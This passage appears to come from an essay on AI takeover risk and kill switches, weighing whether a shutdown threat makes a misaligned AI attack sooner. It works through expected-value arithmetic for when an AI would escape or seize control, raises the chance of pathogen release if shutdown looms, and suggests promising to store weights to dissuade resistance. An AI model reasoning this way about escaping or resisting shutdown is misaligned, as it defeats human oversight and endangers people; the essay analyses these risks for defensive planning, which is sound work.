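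Local controls work only where people cooperate. A site abroad might not have them, and an AI that ran its own site with robots could remove them. They are best suited to the period when AI systems still depend on human workers, and companies would have to install them before that period ended.

### Would a shutdown threat make an AI act sooner?

An AI that knew about measures to disable it might act before people could use them. The forum post *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* describes an AI that cannot safely design its own successor because it has not worked out how to make the successor share its goals. The AI therefore has reason to escape early and secure its own existence. The post suggests kill switches as a form of democratic leverage over such an AI, but a switch could also give it more reason to escape.

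Suppose an AI has a 10 per cent chance of taking over if it acts now, and a 50 per cent chance if it waits until it is more capable. If there is a probability *z* that people shut it down in the meantime, waiting gives it a chance of

(1 − *z*) × 50 per cent

The AI should act now if waiting would give it less than a 10 per cent chance of taking over, which happens when *z* is above 80 per cent. A strong shutdown threat could therefore cause an early attack, but people would still be less likely to lose control. The threat would reduce the AI's chance of taking over from 50 per cent, which it would have by waiting if there were no threat, to 10 per cent. A working switch would probably reduce that chance further.

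The calculation leaves out the people who might die in a failed attack. An AI that expected to lose everything anyway might release a pathogen even if it still needed human workers. The threat of a shutdown could therefore make a takeover less likely and mass destruction more likely, particularly if the AI already had access to such a weapon.

People could reduce this danger by giving the AI something to lose. If a takeover is worth 100 to the AI, acting now has an expected value of 10, while waiting, with a 90 per cent chance of shutdown, is worth only 5. People could promise to store the AI's weights if it does not resist. If the AI valued being stored at 10 because people might run it again one day, waiting would be worth 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14, which is more than acting now. The promise would work only if the AI believed it and cared about being stored. People would also be storing a dangerous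 AI that somebody might steal.

Removing the switches that can disable an AI would not remove a misaligned AI's motive to act early, because companies routinely replace old models and it could expect to be replaced anyway. But people can avoid giving it a deadline. In Payne's simulated crises, one language model used nuclear weapons far more often in games with a fixed end, though those games also had different plots. A government planning to shut down a dangerous AI should therefore keep the date secret, which would be difficult if the AI could read the government's email.
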